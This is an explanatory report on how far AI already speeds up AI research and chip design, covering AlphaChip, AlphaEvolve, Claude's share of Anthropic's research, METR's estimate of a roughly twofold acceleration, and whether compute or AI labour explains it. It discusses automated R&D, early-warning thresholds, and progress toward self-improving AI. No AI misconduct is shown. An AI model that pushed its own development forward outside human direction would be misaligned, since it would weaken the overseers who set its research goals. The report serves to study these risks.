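| Revenue | Number of chips a laboratory can afford | Sales, financing, chip supply and construction |

The software loop can run fastest because it needs no new equipment, but it is also the most vulnerable to a shortage of compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work best where a program can easily check the result, as in coding and mathematics. Efficiency on such tasks could improve rapidly while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy grows much more slowly.

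The chip loop can relieve the shortage only after a delay, because a better design does not help research until a manufacturer has made the chips and a laboratory has installed them. Cunningham and colleagues leave chip research for future work, so their calibration understates the total feedback if AI is already speeding up that research.

In the revenue loop, a better AI model earns more, the laboratory buys more chips, and the chips train a better model. This loop doesn't require AI to do any research. In the extended version of the self-improvement model, the strengths of the software and revenue loops add up, so their sum can exceed 1 even if each is below 1.

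AI companies' revenue has grown about 3× a year while the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year, which works out to about 8 percent more revenue per point. Each 2.718-fold increase in training compute adds 6.5 points, so a rough estimate for the revenue loop is 8 percent times 6.5, or 0.5. Adding the 0.6 for software gives a total of 1.1.

This sum is almost certainly too high. It attributes all revenue growth to better models, although companies also gain customers as people learn to use existing ones. It also assumes that a laboratory's yearly chip purchases rise in proportion to its revenue without affecting chip prices. One company can triple its purchases without much effect on the market, but they can't all do so while the world's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grow 2.5× a year. Investors also supply much of the money, and their expectations can change faster than revenue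 does. Local opposition limits expansion too, and led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

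## AI at work on chips and on AI research: what has been observed

Chip companies and AI laboratories use AI to lay out chips, write code and run experiments, so some of the feedback in these models already exists. An AI system that took over the design of its successors would have to do much more: choose research goals, invent training methods, run the experiments that test them, design better chips, and get those chips made and installed. One test is whether each generation of AI would still produce a better one if people no longer contributed to any of these jobs.

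The number of people a laboratory employs doesn't settle the question because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed even if AI matched human researchers in quality and cost. Even if AI took over the design, the acceleration might not sustain itself, since ideas might become harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them.

Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates current AI's automation of each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic uses a similar Epoch AI scale for its own work. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a level 5 system as one that finds a problem, decides how to address it, develops and tests a solution,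 and deploys it without human involvement. To take over the design, AI would have to reach level 5 on every task that matters.

### Laying out chips

A modern chip contains many large blocks of memory, and their positions determine the length of the wires between components. Longer wires use more power and delay signals. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to place these blocks one at a time. Conventional software then placed the small components, another program scored the layout for wire length and crowding, and reinforcement learning adjusted the network to produce layouts with better scores. The team reported that the system needed less than six hours to match or beat layouts that took engineers months.

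Google named the system AlphaChip in 2024 and reported using it in three generations of its TPU chips. For Trillium (TPU v6e), AlphaChip placed 25 blocks, with wires 6.2 percent shorter on average than in layouts by Google's engineers. For the earlier TPU v5e, it placed 10 blocks, with wires 3.2 percent shorter. Shortening the wires in some blocks by 6 percent doesn't make the whole chip 6 percent faster, and Google hasn't reported how much AlphaChip contributed to Trillium's overall performance. Engineers and conventional design software did the rest of the work, including the architecture, the logic and the checks before manufacture.

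Other researchers have disputed whether AlphaChip beats older methods. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the system and compared it with a commercial tool and with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Both usually did better than the rebuilt system. Cheng and colleagues also found that AlphaChip's method used starting positions from a commercial design tool and did worse without them.

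Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that this wasn't a fair reproduction, because Cheng and colleagues had skipped the pre-training on earlier chip blocks, run a twentieth as many processes to generate practice layouts, used half as many GPUs, and stopped training too early. If these differences explain the poor results, AlphaChip needs both a lot of compute and practice on human-designed blocks to work well. Google's willingness to manufacture the layouts is good evidence that they are usable. It is weaker evidence that they beat the best alternative, because outperforming engineers' layouts doesn't show that AlphaChip would outperform a commercial tool given the same time and compute.

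### Small savings in chips and data centres

AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, uses language models to improve programs (Novikov and colleagues, 2025). Engineers supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write an automatic test that scores each new version. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and the system builds its next proposals on the versions that have scored best so far. The approach works only where a program can score the results.

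| Task | Gain |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| Multiplying matrices in Gemini's training | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% |
| Running the attention step of a Transformer on GPUs | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Simplifying an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU | Removed unnecessary bits |

The circuit is the only one of these results that changed a chip. Google's engineers checked that the new version still gave correct answers, and conventional software later in the design process found the same simplification independently.

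At a growth rate of 1.49× a year, chip price-performance improves by 0.7 percent in about six days and by 1 percent in about nine. The savings are valuable to a company of Google's size, but a single one barely affects the trend. How often AI finds such savings matters much more. If it found a new 1 percent saving every week, these would compound to 68 percent a year, more than the 49 percent annual gain from better chips.

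AlphaEvolve completed a loop in which Gemini models helped speed up the training of Gemini models. However, people chose the target and defined success, and training time fell by only 1 percent.

None of these results shortens the time it takes to manufacture and install chips. The shortages of memory and packaging that limited AI chip production in 2025 would have remained even with perfect chip layouts. Software savings avoid that delay because they apply to chips the company already owns.

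### Writing code and running experiments

The largest reported gains come from software work inside AI laboratories. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its value.

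Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a coding session without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged success. In one case, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, isolated the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally have taken two or three days.

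For each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the 52× result as a real training speed-up, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. AlphaEvolve's saving on Gemini was only 1 percent. AlphaEvolve is an older system, but Gemini's training code also had less waste to remove because engineers had already worked hard on it.

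Anthropic has also let Claude run a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

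Agents did worse when researchers judged their finished work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both of the agents' studies. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. These are only two cases, and researchers who have already answered a question themselves may be hard to satisfy. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's project makes sense, because agents can make thousands of attempts to raise a score, but a score doesn't measure whether a result is interesting or an argument is sound.

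### Choosing what to work on

Anthropic tested the research judgement of several Claude models on 129 moments in real coding sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave each model the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

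These figures overstate Claude's judgement because Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. In a second set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the person's choice only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers chose badly one time in ten, a model with the success rates from both sets would beat them about 24 percent of the time overall. A model that spots bad choices could still help a laboratory a lot, as long as the researcher knows when to follow its suggestions. Choosing the next step in a session is also much easier than choosing a research programme, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

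OpenAI similarly distinguishes doing research from directing it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's models have improved faster on benchmarks than at the company's own research.

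According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning. That goal is much closer to inventing new methods than what the intern is defined to do.

### What it means to lead 26 percent of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. As of August, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

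According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks, which it extracted from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the automation levels.

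The index therefore depends on Claude twice, and both copies could miss the same things. Work that leaves a written record may also be easier to automate than conversations about what to do next. Anthropic could check both problems by having outside researchers watch people do a random sample of tasks and then rate those tasks. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large for small rating errors to explain, but it also reflects the choice of threshold, because a modest improvement in reliability could move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 within a few months.

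Suppose the tasks in the 26 percent once took 26 percent of all research time, and Claude now does them instantly. If everything else takes as long as before, research becomes 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from tasks that people and AI do together. Engineers call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already encountered it, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

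### Has Anthropic's progress sped up?

In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in a private version of the report was a speed-up of just under two. METR, which had access to that version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

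In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation that drew on internal scores, compute data, surveys and about 15 interviews. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised the team. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

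METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

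Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

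The public data are less clear. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described the rise of the ECI frontier since September 2024 as linear, without any recent doubling. Both findings can be true, because METR included internal models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi argues that the acceleration is clear only when these models are in the data. With public models alone, one could still explain the change as a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared.

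Anthropic may also have been catching up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic's models had lagged on the ECI, and METR lists unusually slow early growth among the reasons its own estimate could be too high. A company catching up to the frontier will improve faster than the frontier while it does so, even if AI does none of its research. Testing this would require several more months of data from Anthropic, or the same internal measurements from OpenAI and Google.

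Staff report larger gains in surveys, but this evidence is weaker. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. By autumn, staff who used the most capable internal model gave an average estimate of about 12-fold in informal polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express. In a wider survey by METR (2026), workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and they expected a 2.5-fold increase in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated their gains.

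METR (2026) had earlier criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. People can report how much faster they write code more reliably than they can estimate how much sooner the next model will be ready. A researcher who writes code ten times as fast may spend more time waiting for results.

### Did faster chips do this?

Every well-documented case combined computing power with new training methods, software tools and human direction. AlphaChip needed reinforcement learning and circuit blocks that people had designed. AlphaEvolve needed language models and engineer-written tests. Claude uses software tools to run code, and Anthropic's staff choose the problems it works on.

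Chips also improved too slowly to be the sole cause of the gains at Anthropic. Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks rose from 26 to 76 percent in six months, a period in which chip price-performance, growing at 1.49× a year, rises about 22 percent. Over the 11 months in which the training-code test result rose from 3× to 52×, price-performance grew about 1.4×. An old model on a faster chip writes the same answers sooner, so faster hardware wouldn't have turned most of its failures into successes.

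Larger purchases of compute could still have mattered a great deal. Todd suggests that Anthropic may have trained Mythos Preview with an unusually large amount of compute, because it is priced at about five times as much as earlier models and so may be five times as large. Such a jump in compute would bring progress forward, but Anthropic couldn't repeat it every few months. METR, which had access to the internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have kept growing at its old pace and produced much of the underlying progress.

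METR's finding doesn't rule out experimental compute, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers an important cause. If AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

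Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If experimental compute stays on its old trend, doubling the pace takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour. If compute rises in proportion to labour, doubling both is enough.

However, METR measured capability, which depends on training compute as well as software. If training compute supplied 41 to 59 percent of earlier progress and kept growing at the same pace, software progress must have become 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Greenblatt's formula then gives these requirements.

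| Software progress, relative to the old pace | Labour needed if experimental compute stays on trend | Labour and experimental compute needed if both rise together |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.5× | 2× each |
| 2.7× | 6× | 2.7× each |
| 3.5× | 10× | 3.5× each |

Labour alone would have to rise 6- to 10-fold to explain a doubling of capability growth. That fits the staff's estimate of 12-fold but is well above the estimates in METR's wider survey. If staff overestimate their productivity, as METR suspects, labour alone may not explain the doubling. Less labour would be needed if experimental compute also rose, if the acceleration was smaller, which METR's interval allows, or if better training data, which the formula leaves out, contributed.

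Tadepalli reports that METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but argues that the true share is below half. The formula also gives a share below half. When labour and experimental compute rise in proportion, labour supplies 55 percent of their joint gain on a log scale, and 55 percent of 80 percent is 44 percent. But Tadepalli infers the rise in compute from Anthropic's incentives, so this explanation is plausible but not measured. Anthropic's total spending on compute doesn't show how much experimental compute rose, because it includes the cost of serving customers.

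The two causes are also hard to separate because AI labour runs on chips. Anthropic's 30,000 agents use inference compute, as do OpenAI's fast-growing internal coding assistants. A laboratory that doubles its agents has bought more hardware, but an economist could record the result as more labour. Better chips would explain only part of that extra capacity. If better chips supply the usual quarter of compute growth, and experimental compute supplies 45 percent of the joint gain, then better chips account for about 11 percent of that gain.

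### What evidence would separate the causes

A swap test like the one for SAT solvers could separate the effect of better models from that of larger compute budgets. A laboratory would randomly assign comparable research teams to use either its 2025 or its 2026 model, with either its 2025 or its 2026 compute budget for experiments and agents. After a few months, it would measure how much each team had reduced the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability.

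If teams with the old model and the new budget did almost as well as teams with both the new model and the new budget, hardware would explain most of the acceleration. If teams with the new model and the old budget did almost as well, the better model would explain most of it. If only teams with both gained much, neither would explain the acceleration alone. To separate the effect of better chips from the effect of buying more chips, the laboratory would also need to give some teams the same number of chips from an older generation.

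Existing records could narrow the range more cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The last figure would measure invention better than a count of merged code, because one new training method can matter more than a million lines of routine code.

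Testing whether AI can choose its own goals requires a different experiment. A laboratory could give agents a budget and a general aim, such as making the next model better at science, and let them choose the problems, design the tests and decide when to stop. Researchers who didn't know whether people or AI had directed each project could then judge the results. According to McCandlish, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR heard indications that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, and it found no bottleneck likely to halt progress in the next 12 months, although new information had changed its assessment of bottlenecks several times.
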